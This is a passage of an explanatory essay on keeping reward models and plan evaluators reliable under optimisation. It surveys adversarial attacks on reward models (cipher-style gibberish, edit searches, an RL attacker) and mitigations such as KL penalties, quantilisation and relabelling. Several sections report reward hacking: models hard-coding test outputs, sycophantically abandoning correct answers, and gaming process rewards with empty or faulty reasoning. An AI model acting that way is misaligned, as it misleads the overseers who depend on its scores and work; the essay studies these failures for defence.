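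Suppose $\lambda=10$ and an average answer scores 0. If the target scores an answer at 1.5 and the second model scores it at −2, the attacker's reward is $1.5+20=21.5$. If both models score a bad answer at 1.5, the reward is $1.5-15=-13.5$. The attacker therefore learns to avoid the errors that the two models share, and these errors never enter the training data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that every model overrates. Such errors are likely when the models learn from the same data, and in one experiment the two models differed only in the order of their training data.

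The label can also be wrong in the other direction. If the target correctly gives an unusual answer a high score but the second model can't evaluate it properly, the method labels a good answer as bad. This may be a small loss for a chatbot, but in an evaluator of plans it would discourage the new ideas that people wanted a powerful optimiser to produce.

To check whether disagreement indicates poor quality, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth and trained two smaller models on its labels. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers. Disagreement is thus a reasonable substitute for a label when it is large, but close to useless when it is small.

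Human judges confirmed that the attacker had fooled three leading reward models, succeeding in 100% of cases against the one with 27 billion parameters, 83% against the one with 70 billion and 79% against the one with 340 billion. The first model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle and the third to answers without punctuation.

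The team then retrained much smaller reward models, with eight billion parameters, and used them to train chatbots. A chatbot trained against a hardened model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as one trained against an ordinary model. In the artificial setting, its best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that the improvement lasted longer. The whole procedure took 672 hours on A100 processors, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

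The team stopped after two rounds, when the attacker no longer succeeded. Adding many more than 1,000 attack examples made the resulting chatbots worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest this may be because the attacks were too similar. The attacker's final failure could therefore mean that the reward model had become robust, or that the attacker had run out of variations on a few tricks.

A later comparison suggests that many errors remained. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Adv-RM against their own method, which trains an "auditor" to detect exploitation from the reward model's internal activations and lowers the reward for answers that look exploitative. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column shows how often the model is sycophantic, which here means that it abandons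 a correct answer when the user disagrees. The second shows how often it games programming tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the new method's attacks | 43.1% | 32.3% |
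| Ordinary reward model with the auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM undid about 60% of the rise in sycophancy and 39% of the rise in gaming. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining rise to biases that both reward models learned from the same data, a weakness to be expected from the attacker's reward. They had an interest in beating Adv-RM, so the exact gap needs independent confirmation.

They also describe retraining as a one-time fix that a model under training can eventually get round. But they freeze the auditor during the final training too, so this can't fully explain its advantage. A better explanation may be that the auditor uses more information. For 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers chosen for their high rewards, the average rewards were 0.91 and 0.89, whereas the auditor's average scores were 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's activations evidently contained a distinction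 that its final score did not reflect.

### Whether resistance carries over to other attacks

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured how well training against one kind of attack protects against another. They studied reward models and two kinds of model that rank search results. To attack a reward model, they edited an answer that should lose a comparison until it scored higher than the answer that should win. They allowed up to 512 edits, with 256 candidates at each step. In a separate attack, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into the better answer and counted any rise in its score as a failure.

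The table shows results for a reward model with three billion parameters. Each cell gives the attack's success rate and, for the three editing attacks, the average number of edits, counting each unsuccessful attempt as 512 edits.

| Trained against | Typing errors and moved words | Gradient-guided word swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
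| Typing errors and moved words | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Small changes to the numbers that represent words | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| All four | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

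The most informative test uses plausible word swaps proposed by a separate language model, because none of the training included them. Combined training raised the average number of edits from 49 to 83, so some resistance carried over, but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The injury classifier improved similarly, in that its failures took longer to find but could still be found.

Training against one attack can make another easier. Training one of the search models against inserted sentences nearly eliminated the failures they caused. However, attacks using gradient-guided swaps then succeeded every time, up from 97.9%, and needed 52 swaps on average, down from 62.

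The labels in this experiment depend on Tamber and colleagues' assumption that the edited answer is still worse than its rival. This is surely right for typing errors, but a long series of plausible word swaps could in principle turn a wrong answer into a right one, just as a few strokes can turn a 3 into a 5. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be labelling errors, though people would have to read the edited answers to find out.

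Hardening a reward model by training it against several attacks did help when the model was then used to train a chatbot. Another language model compared answers from chatbots trained with hardened and ordinary reward models. At one setting, it chose the hardened model's chatbot 46.1% of the time and the other 39.9%, and the rest were ties. At a second setting, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. Both differences are statistically significant but modest. The chatbots trained with hardened models also tended to drift less from their starting point, which is consistent with their having exploited fewer errors.

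In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) also tested transfer. They collected pairs of good and "hacked" answers, where the hacked answer keeps the good one's appearance but contains a flaw, such as a citation to a false authority. They then retrained eight reward models on ordinary comparisons mixed with pairs about law, policy and compliance. Their test included two kinds of flaw absent from those pairs, namely answers to a different question and polished writing that hides mistakes. They tried two mixtures, and with the one that had the smaller share of hacked pairs, five of the eight models gained less than two percentage points on each kind, and some of these did not improve at all. The largest gain on either kind was about ten points. The training set contained fewer than 200 hacked pairs, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a large collection could do.

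Liu and colleagues had more success by changing the reward model directly. This type of reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of its last activations. They found the directions in which activations for good answers differ from those for hacked answers that had fooled the model, and removed those directions from the weights. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, the edited models preferred the good answer 21 percentage points more often on average. On other kinds of flaw, five models improved and three became slightly worse. The team did not train a chatbot against the edited models, so we don't know how well they would hold up against an optimiser that adapts.

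Beigi and colleagues found that their auditor transferred well between sycophancy and a bias towards long answers. An auditor trained on one of these problems and tested on the other scored a randomly chosen genuine answer above a randomly chosen exploitative one 75% to 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For transfer between either of these problems and gaming tests, the figure fell to 55% to 62%. Training can therefore cover failures that resemble those already found, but a strong optimiser has a strong incentive to look for different ones.

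### Failures beyond the trainers' search

In Adv-RM, the attacker searches among texts that a language model would naturally write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its attacker also writes ordinary text, but a fixed table then replaces each token with another, much like a substitution cipher. The attacker learns from the reward model's score for the scrambled text and needs no access to the model's parameters.

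The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a standard test of reward models. GPT-5's answers to the test prompts scored an average of 17.5. With a random substitution table, the attacker's gibberish averaged 43.8, and all 800 samples outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. With a table made using another model's token numbering, the gibberish averaged 33.6 and outscored GPT-5's answer 97.6% of the time. Gibberish also outscored GPT-5's answers more than 90% of the time on a second reward model.

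Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 on the main target and never scored higher than GPT-5, so a tester who tried only these would have concluded that the reward model handles gibberish correctly. Shortening the attacks could also hide the problem. In the version with the other model's numbering, the first 1,792 tokens of an attack scored about 7, well below the GPT-5 average, but the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30.

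People can label gibberish at a glance, so this case lacked only an adequate search. A filter for readable text might stop these attacks, and nobody could carry out a plan made of gibberish. A readable but harmful plan with a high-scoring stretch of gibberish in an appendix would be more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues did not test that, although one of the models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked did reward gibberish in the middle of longer text. Zhang and colleagues also did not test a defence, so their results show how much a search can miss, but not whether training on such attacks would work.

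An evaluator may also fail when nobody sets out to attack it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a small language model with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using the process reward as the only feedback.

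With one Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. The language model had learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. To see how much of the gain came from style, the team rephrased the model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average reward from 0.64 to 0.47. The original language model scored 0.25, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain.

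With the other reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model answered every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. This reward model penalises mistakes, and a solution that makes no mathematical claim contains none. The equivalent for plans would be an evaluator that deducts points for risks and so gives its highest score to a plan to do nothing.

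Qwen's model had resisted a more obviously hostile test, in which Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. On new problems, the tokens they found lowered the model's average score from 0.29 to 0.25. Someone who ran only this test might have called the model robust. In the reinforcement learning experiment, low accuracy was to be expected because the language model was small and the problems were hard, but it is worrying that the reward rose so far while accuracy stayed low.

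### Whether larger evaluators are more robust

Christiano's prediction gives reason to hope that larger evaluators will be harder to exploit. The gradient search by Tiwari and colleagues offers some support. It raised the average score of faulty solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, but only from 0.32 to 0.38 with the 7-billion-parameter version. Each average covers only eight solutions.

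Liu and colleagues made a wider comparison, of eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, but the result is less clear. The smallest model scored the good answer above the hacked one in 67.5% of pairs, the lowest rate. The largest did so in 79.9%, but a model with three billion parameters reached 82.8% and one with eight billion reached 84.1%. These models differ in training as well as size, so the two InternLM2 models make a better comparison. Their rate rose from 70.0% at 1.8 billion parameters to 79.9% at 20 billion, but on answers that claimed false or unsupported authority it fell from 90% to 84%.

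The attacker in Adv-RM also succeeded 79% of the time against a model with 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent failures. But Christiano's claim combines size with more data and adversarial training. Testing it would require training reward models of several sizes against the same attacks and measuring how quickly a new attacker succeeds against each, which none of these studies does. For images, Bartoldson and colleagues projected that accuracy under attack would level off near the human rate, which gives some support to Christiano's view of small pixel changes.

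People can also easily credit size with improvements that have another cause. One reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* said that large image models no longer rely too much on texture and too little on shape. The original commenter asked whether this was due to the models' size or to a deliberate correction by their developers. The same doubt applies to reward models, since developers usually change the training data and methods when they build a larger one.

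### What a test without errors shows

After retraining, it is natural to try the evaluator on fresh random plans. Suppose that it makes no errors on $n$ of them. If its true error rate were $q$, the chance of such a clean result would be

$$(1-q)^n\approx e^{-qn}$$

This equals 5% when $qn=\ln 20\approx 3$. A higher error rate would make the clean result even less likely, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. This is the rule of three, which gave the earlier limit of three in ten million.

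The rule assumes that the plans are independent, that they come from the same source as the plans the evaluator will later score, and that the labels are correct. It also requires many labels. The 100 experts in the earlier example together judge 20 plans per working day, so they would produce 4,400 labels a year. If the evaluator made no errors on a year's worth of plans, that would only show that its error rate is below about one in 1,500. Ten million labels would take the experts nearly 2,300 years.

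Even ten million correct labels would say nothing about the worst plan. The network in *Adversarial Spheres*, the experiment with two concentric spheres, made no errors on ten million random points, yet most axes of its boundary were in the wrong place. A simplified version shows how both can be true. Let the network place a point $x$ on the outer sphere if

$$\sum_i a_i x_i^2>1$$

and on the inner sphere otherwise. The spheres have radius 1 and 1.3, so the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1 or 1.69. If every coefficient $a_i$ were 0.8, the sum would be 0.8 for every inner point and about 1.35 for every outer one, and the network would never be wrong.

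Now suppose there are 500 dimensions and training has produced coefficients of 1.2 for half of them and 0.4 for the rest. The average is still 0.8. A random point has its squared length spread almost evenly over the dimensions, so its sum is again close to 0.8 or 1.35 and the network classifies it correctly. The network misclassifies an inner point only if more than three quarters of the point's squared length lies in the dimensions with the larger coefficient. The chance of that is about one in $10^{17}$, so ten million random points would almost certainly include no such point.

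But an inner point on any of the first 250 axes has a sum of 1.2, so the network places it on the outer sphere. An outer point on any of the other 250 axes has a sum of $1.69\times0.4\approx0.68$, so the network places it on the inner sphere. Every one of the 500 axes therefore contains a misclassified point, and anyone who follows the gradient will quickly find one.

The example also shows how retraining can fail to generalise. A point on the first axis has only one nonzero coordinate, so training on it changes only $a_1$ and leaves the other 499 coefficients unchanged. The trainers would have to find and correct the errors one axis at a time. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks, a person would notice long before the millionth point that every length is exactly 1 or 1.3. Learning this rule would correct all the network's errors at once.

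### Deciding whether the training is finished

When the attacker they trained against fails, trainers should test the evaluator with new attackers that start from scratch and use different methods before they stop. In the Go experiments, a new attacker won most of its games against a program that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence, though it no longer did so once the program searched more before each move. At least one test of an evaluator should be ordinary reinforcement learning against its score, which Tiwari and colleagues recommend before deployment. This test would have exposed the weakness in Qwen's model that the gradient search missed.

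By the rule of three, if 60 independently built attackers all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of attackers of the same kind would succeed. A superintelligent optimiser is a different kind of attacker, so this bound does not apply to it, however many ordinary attackers we test.

The attackers should also design their attacks after the defence is complete, with access to the evaluator and a list of the attacks used in training, so that they can look for whatever the trainers left out. A collection of old attacks is still useful for checking that earlier repairs have lasted, but an evaluator can pass by learning to recognise that collection. Training can also teach a model to recognise when it is being tested, so good test results may not carry over to real use.

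Trainers should record how much effort it takes to find each failure and compare it with the effort available to the optimiser. Suppose an attacker used to find one failure for every 10,000 plans it tried, and after retraining finds one for every 20,000. An optimiser that tries ten million plans in the same way would still find about 500. If finding a failure took 100 million attempts on average, an optimiser with a million attempts would have about a 1% chance of finding one. That would be reassuring only if the optimiser searched no better than the attacker. A small testing budget can also make an evaluator look much safer than it is. Tamber and colleagues chose a large one after finding that smaller budgets made their models seem misleadingly robust.

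The people or systems that judge the test should be independent of the labels used in training. Bukharin and colleagues found that human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, while a large language model confirmed only 24%. They suspect that the attacks may have fooled the language model as well. If trainers had used it for the final check, they would have missed most of the failures.

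For plans, a second group of experts could judge the test cases with more time and without seeing the evaluator's score or the first group's verdicts. They might still make the same mistakes as the first group, so some test cases, such as software with hidden tests, should have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If new attackers still find failures within the optimiser's budget, the trainers can run another round of training or reduce the budget.

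## Limiting the search when the evaluator cannot be made reliable

Designers can still use an evaluator with known flaws if they limit how much the optimiser searches for high-scoring outputs. To set that limit, they need to know how much search is possible before the evaluator's scores stop being useful.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation begins when higher scores from the evaluator start to go with worse true outcomes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where this happens. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked the gold score.

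To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, they compared its policy, meaning the probability with which it produces each possible output, before and after. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_0$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the policies are identical. If $\pi$ keeps only the best 1% of the initial policy's outputs, in their original proportions, the divergence is $\log 100\approx4.6$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Gao and colleagues use the square root, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, as their distance. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the highest scorer, the divergence is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$.

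The gold score, relative to its starting value, followed one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ the damage from the evaluator's errors, and each method has its own values. The gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The table uses invented coefficients, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$.

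| Answers drawn | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| 1 billion | 4.4 | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

In best-of-$n$ sampling, most of the benefit comes from the first hundred draws. In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, it peaks at 1.8 at a distance of 4.5, and the gain has vanished by a distance of 12.2. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same progress, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. The score being optimised keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

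The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model as the optimiser hardly moved the peak, but the team tried only two sizes.

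The experiment leaves out any gap between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues also note that their language models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for systems that can. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, explains that small experiments would miss this because an adversary that arises from the system's own optimisation does not appear until the optimisation is powerful enough.

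Some training methods adjust the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimise, and that the reinforcement learning curve fits them. It used another AI model's preferences in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of search depends on the amount of training data. In their model, the true values of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $M$ comparisons, no policy within a divergence of $K$ can improve the average true value by more than

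$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2aM)\}}$$

where $a$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation. The 100 experts in the labelling example could supply at most 4,400 comparisons a year. Even if every answer were relevant to every question, these would support only about 9 nats, or best-of-$n$ sampling with about 24,000 draws. More labels help very slowly. Doubling the ceiling takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, so 1,000 would have to become a trillion.

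In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, the predicted dependence on $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score reached. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about equally well. The theory assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance, without looking at the optimiser's output. Labelling the optimiser's latest output might work better, but Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

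### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Developers who train chatbots against a reward model commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $U$ is the evaluator's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The evaluator learned from outputs much like those of $\pi_0$, so the hope is that its errors stay small nearby. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

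The penalty can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the trusted policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence from the trusted policy. If the true values are light-tailed and only the errors are heavy-tailed, such a policy can have practically no more true value than the trusted one.

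Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that errors above a million occur once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 outputs raises its average score by at least 10, but diverges from the trusted policy by less than 0.0002 nats. If the chance were $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the same rise would require a divergence of about 10 nats, however large the errors. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors and true values are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit.

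Kwa and colleagues scored random strings and ordinary generated text with two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring text. A policy that output the best text from this search 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. However, they could not search the whole space, and the gibberish attacks on other reward models show how much random strings can miss. Light tails are also not enough to prevent over-optimisation, since it occurs in practice. They suspect this happens because errors are not independent of true value, for example when the features that produce a large error also make an answer worse.

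Bounding the score, say between 0 and 1, rules out arbitrarily extreme scores, but it can also hide important differences between outcomes. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading system with a capped reward has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

Even a strict limit on divergence gives weak protection against rare disasters, because divergence is an average. Suppose the trusted policy produces a disastrous plan once in a million. If the optimised policy produces one with probability $u$, the divergence needs to be no more than

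$$u\log\frac{u}{10^{-6}}+(1-u)\log\frac{1-u}{1-10^{-6}}$$

A limit of 1 nat therefore allows $u$ to reach 9.5%.

Using the penalty requires a trusted policy but not an explicit attack set. The labels need to be right for outputs that this policy would plausibly produce, including rare ones if their scores can be extreme. The drawback is that the optimiser can't move far from what the trusted policy already does, and a superintelligent optimiser would presumably be most useful for plans that nobody else would have proposed.

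### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that controls rare events directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of her work, gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Her *quantiliser* chooses a plan as follows:

1. It starts from a trusted distribution $P$ over plans, such as the plans that competent people would write.
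2. It ranks the plans by the evaluator's score.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked plans that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under $P$.

As the closed-form definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) makes explicit, a plan $x$ above the threshold has probability $P(x)/q$, a plan below it has probability zero, and plans exactly on the threshold share what is left. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If the trusted distribution produces some kind of disaster with probability $p$, the quantiliser therefore produces it with probability at most

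$$\frac{p}{q}$$

With $q=0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the chance of disaster is at most one in ten thousand, even if the evaluator gives every disastrous plan its highest score. This quantiliser diverges from $P$ by 4.6 nats. If the only constraint were a 4.6-nat limit on divergence, the probability of disaster could reach about 38%.

Best-of-$n$ sampling from $P$ has a similar guarantee, since the chance that any of the $n$ plans is disastrous is at most $np$. For the best of 100 plans, the bound is again one in ten thousand. *Embedded Agency* compares the idea to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random choice is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apple.

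A smaller $q$ gives better plans but a weaker guarantee. If the evaluator's scores are normally distributed under $P$, the top 1% of plans score on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top millionth score 4.9 above it. But for the top millionth, $p/q$ equals 1 in this example, so the bound no longer excludes anything.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee. A system that takes a 1-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Designers also have to apply the method to whole plans rather than to each choice separately. If a system makes ten successive choices and takes each from the top 1%, a particular sequence can become $100^{10}$ times as likely as under $P$, which makes the bound useless.

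Quantilisation replaces the attack set with a distribution in which disasters are known to be rare. It doesn't need correct labels for the disasters, but someone has to establish how rare they are. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in a million requires labelling about three million plans and finding no disasters, which would take the 100 experts nearly 700 years. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. Plans written by people are an obvious source, but some have been disastrous, and a model trained to imitate people adds its own errors.

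Quantilising reduces capability. A quantiliser based on human plans with $q=0.01$ will usually find a plan as good as the best of about a hundred human attempts, but in practice it will never choose a brilliant plan whose probability under $P$ is $10^{-30}$. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that methods that make a system optimise less strongly will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It also discusses training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon and relies on approval for longer-term effects. In experiments it cites by Farquhar and colleagues, this training stopped language models from learning to exploit their reward over several steps. However, people must then judge from a plan's first steps whether it is likely to turn out well, so the method still depends on the labeller.

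### Pessimistic scoring

Pessimistic methods lower a plan's score when the evaluator may be wrong about it. One way is to train several evaluators and either use their lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on this approach. Coste and colleagues found that it reduces exploitation of reward models, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that a policy can still exploit features that all the reward models overrate. Adversarially trained reward models had the same weakness when their training relied on disagreement.

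Ono and colleagues' own method needs only one reward model. For each question, the language model writes several answers. Training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The difference from the average is the answer's advantage, and if its sign is wrong, training pushes in the wrong direction. Because the score is again a weighted sum of the reward model's last activations, they can calculate how far the weights would have to move before the sign flipped:

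$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

Let $\Delta_j = |A_j|/\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$, where $A_j$ is the advantage of answer $j$, $h_j$ is its activations and $\bar h$ is the group's average activations. Training multiplies the answer's influence by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to guard against. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but one's activations are at a distance of 2 from the average and the other's are at a distance of 10. With $\epsilon=0.04$, the closer answer keeps 84% of its influence and the more distant one keeps 20%. If $\epsilon$ is greater than $\Delta_j$, the factor becomes negative and training pushes against the original score. On two standard tasks, the method outperformed the methods it was compared with in most settings. It protects against small errors in the final weights, but an error in the activations may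 be far larger than any $\epsilon$ a trainer would choose.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, are pessimistic about a much wider class of errors. They assume only that the evaluator's score has a correlation of $r$ with true value on the plans of a trusted policy. Many functions satisfy this, and their method looks for the policy that does best if the true value is the least favourable one. The change in average true value, compared with the trusted policy, is then at least

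$$r s-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-s^2}$$

where $s$ is the rise in the evaluator's average score. The formula measures score and value in standard deviations under the trusted policy. $\chi^2$ is another measure of departure from that policy, and it equals $1/q-1$ for a policy that keeps only the top fraction $q$ of plans. The table applies the formula to normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.9.

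| Plans kept | Rise in evaluator's score | Guaranteed change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | +0.46 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | +0.64 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | +0.52 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | −1.78 |

A correlation of 0.9 would be excellent for an evaluator of plans, but it justifies very little selection. By the time the optimiser keeps only the top 1% of plans, the worst-case outcome is far below where it started. The real outcome would usually be better, because the errors need not be as unfavourable as possible. In five simulated environments, the team's method had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departure from the trusted policy.

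The guarantee covers only plans that the trusted policy sometimes produces. For other plans, the correlation doesn't constrain the true value, and the least favourable value can be arbitrarily bad. Pessimistic scoring therefore replaces the list of possible attacks with a list of possible evaluator errors, which must include the real one. The labels must be good enough to estimate $r$ or to make several evaluators disagree where their scores are unreliable. A very pessimistic evaluator will reject most novel plans, including good ones.

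### Repeated relabelling

The remaining option is to let the optimiser go further, but in stages. Trainers optimise a little against the current evaluator, ask people to label the plans the optimiser now produces, retrain the evaluator on those labels, and repeat. Each evaluator only has to be right about plans near the current policy, and people see those plans before optimisation continues.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of a total distance $d$, the gold score rises by

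$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

compared with a single round. With the coefficients used earlier, one round that covers a distance of 12.2 ends with no gain at all, while four rounds would end with a gold score of about 6.8. The calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

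A commenter on FAR AI's essay on vulnerable machine learning systems argues that an evaluator does not need to withstand unlimited optimisation. If people give feedback often enough, it only has to be right on average about the current policy, and each batch of labels permits a little more optimisation. An evaluator that is easy to exploit would then just need more labels. Larger models have tended to learn from fewer examples, and companies have a commercial reason to continue that trend. The argument assumes that the optimiser cannot fool the people giving feedback, which the commenter regards as a separate problem.

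Adam Gleave agrees that enough rounds would probably produce an accurate evaluator, but doubts that so many rounds would be practical. The number may grow in proportion to the complexity of the task if the evaluator generalises well from each correction, but exponentially if people have to correct most failures individually. Suppose that plans vary in 20 yes-or-no features. An evaluator that learns what each feature contributes might need a few dozen corrections, while one that has to learn every combination separately would need about a million. In the exponential case, Gleave says, developers might as well drop the evaluator and train on human judgements directly. He adds that deliberate adversarial training has left models vulnerable, and sees no reason why the accidental kind that happens during relabelling should work better.

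The commenter replies that training on human feedback works well enough to be popular, and that flaws in the evaluator make its results worse only gradually. Gleave thinks this may change when developers want systems that do much better than people. So far, feedback has mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Teaching it new ones would take many more training steps, and people might not be able to label fast enough to stop the optimiser from exploiting the evaluator.

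They also disagree about how much harm a temporary error does. The commenter expects a system that exploits its evaluator to be less useful, but not dangerous. Gleave worries that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while might strengthen a part of the system that works against its makers, and that later corrections might teach this part to hide. He suggests a stricter procedure in which, after each round, trainers discard the optimised system, return to the last version that people approved, and retrain it with the corrected evaluator. They would move on only when people approved of the result. This would take many more labels, and the number of extra labels would show how much the evaluator's weakness matters.

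Repeated relabelling does not require an attack set in advance, because running the optimiser reveals its attacks. But it needs a constant supply of correct labels for increasingly unfamiliar plans. It is slower at first, and it can take the optimiser only as far as people can still judge the plans.

### Failures that people cannot undo

Much of this disagreement depends on what happens before a mistake is corrected. The commenter says the argument assumes low stakes, where no single mistake matters much. Suppose 1,000 of an optimiser's plans go into effect each week. In the first week 1% of them are bad, and relabelling halves that percentage every week. The total would be about 20 bad plans. If each wastes £100,000, they cost about £2 million, which may be a reasonable price for a system that keeps improving.

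If each of those plans would be an irreversible catastrophe, the same improvement is worthless, because the chance of avoiding all of them is $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. To keep the total risk to 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in 200,000 in the first week, before relabelling had corrected anything. The evaluator would therefore have to be reliable from the start, which repeated relabelling was supposed to make unnecessary.

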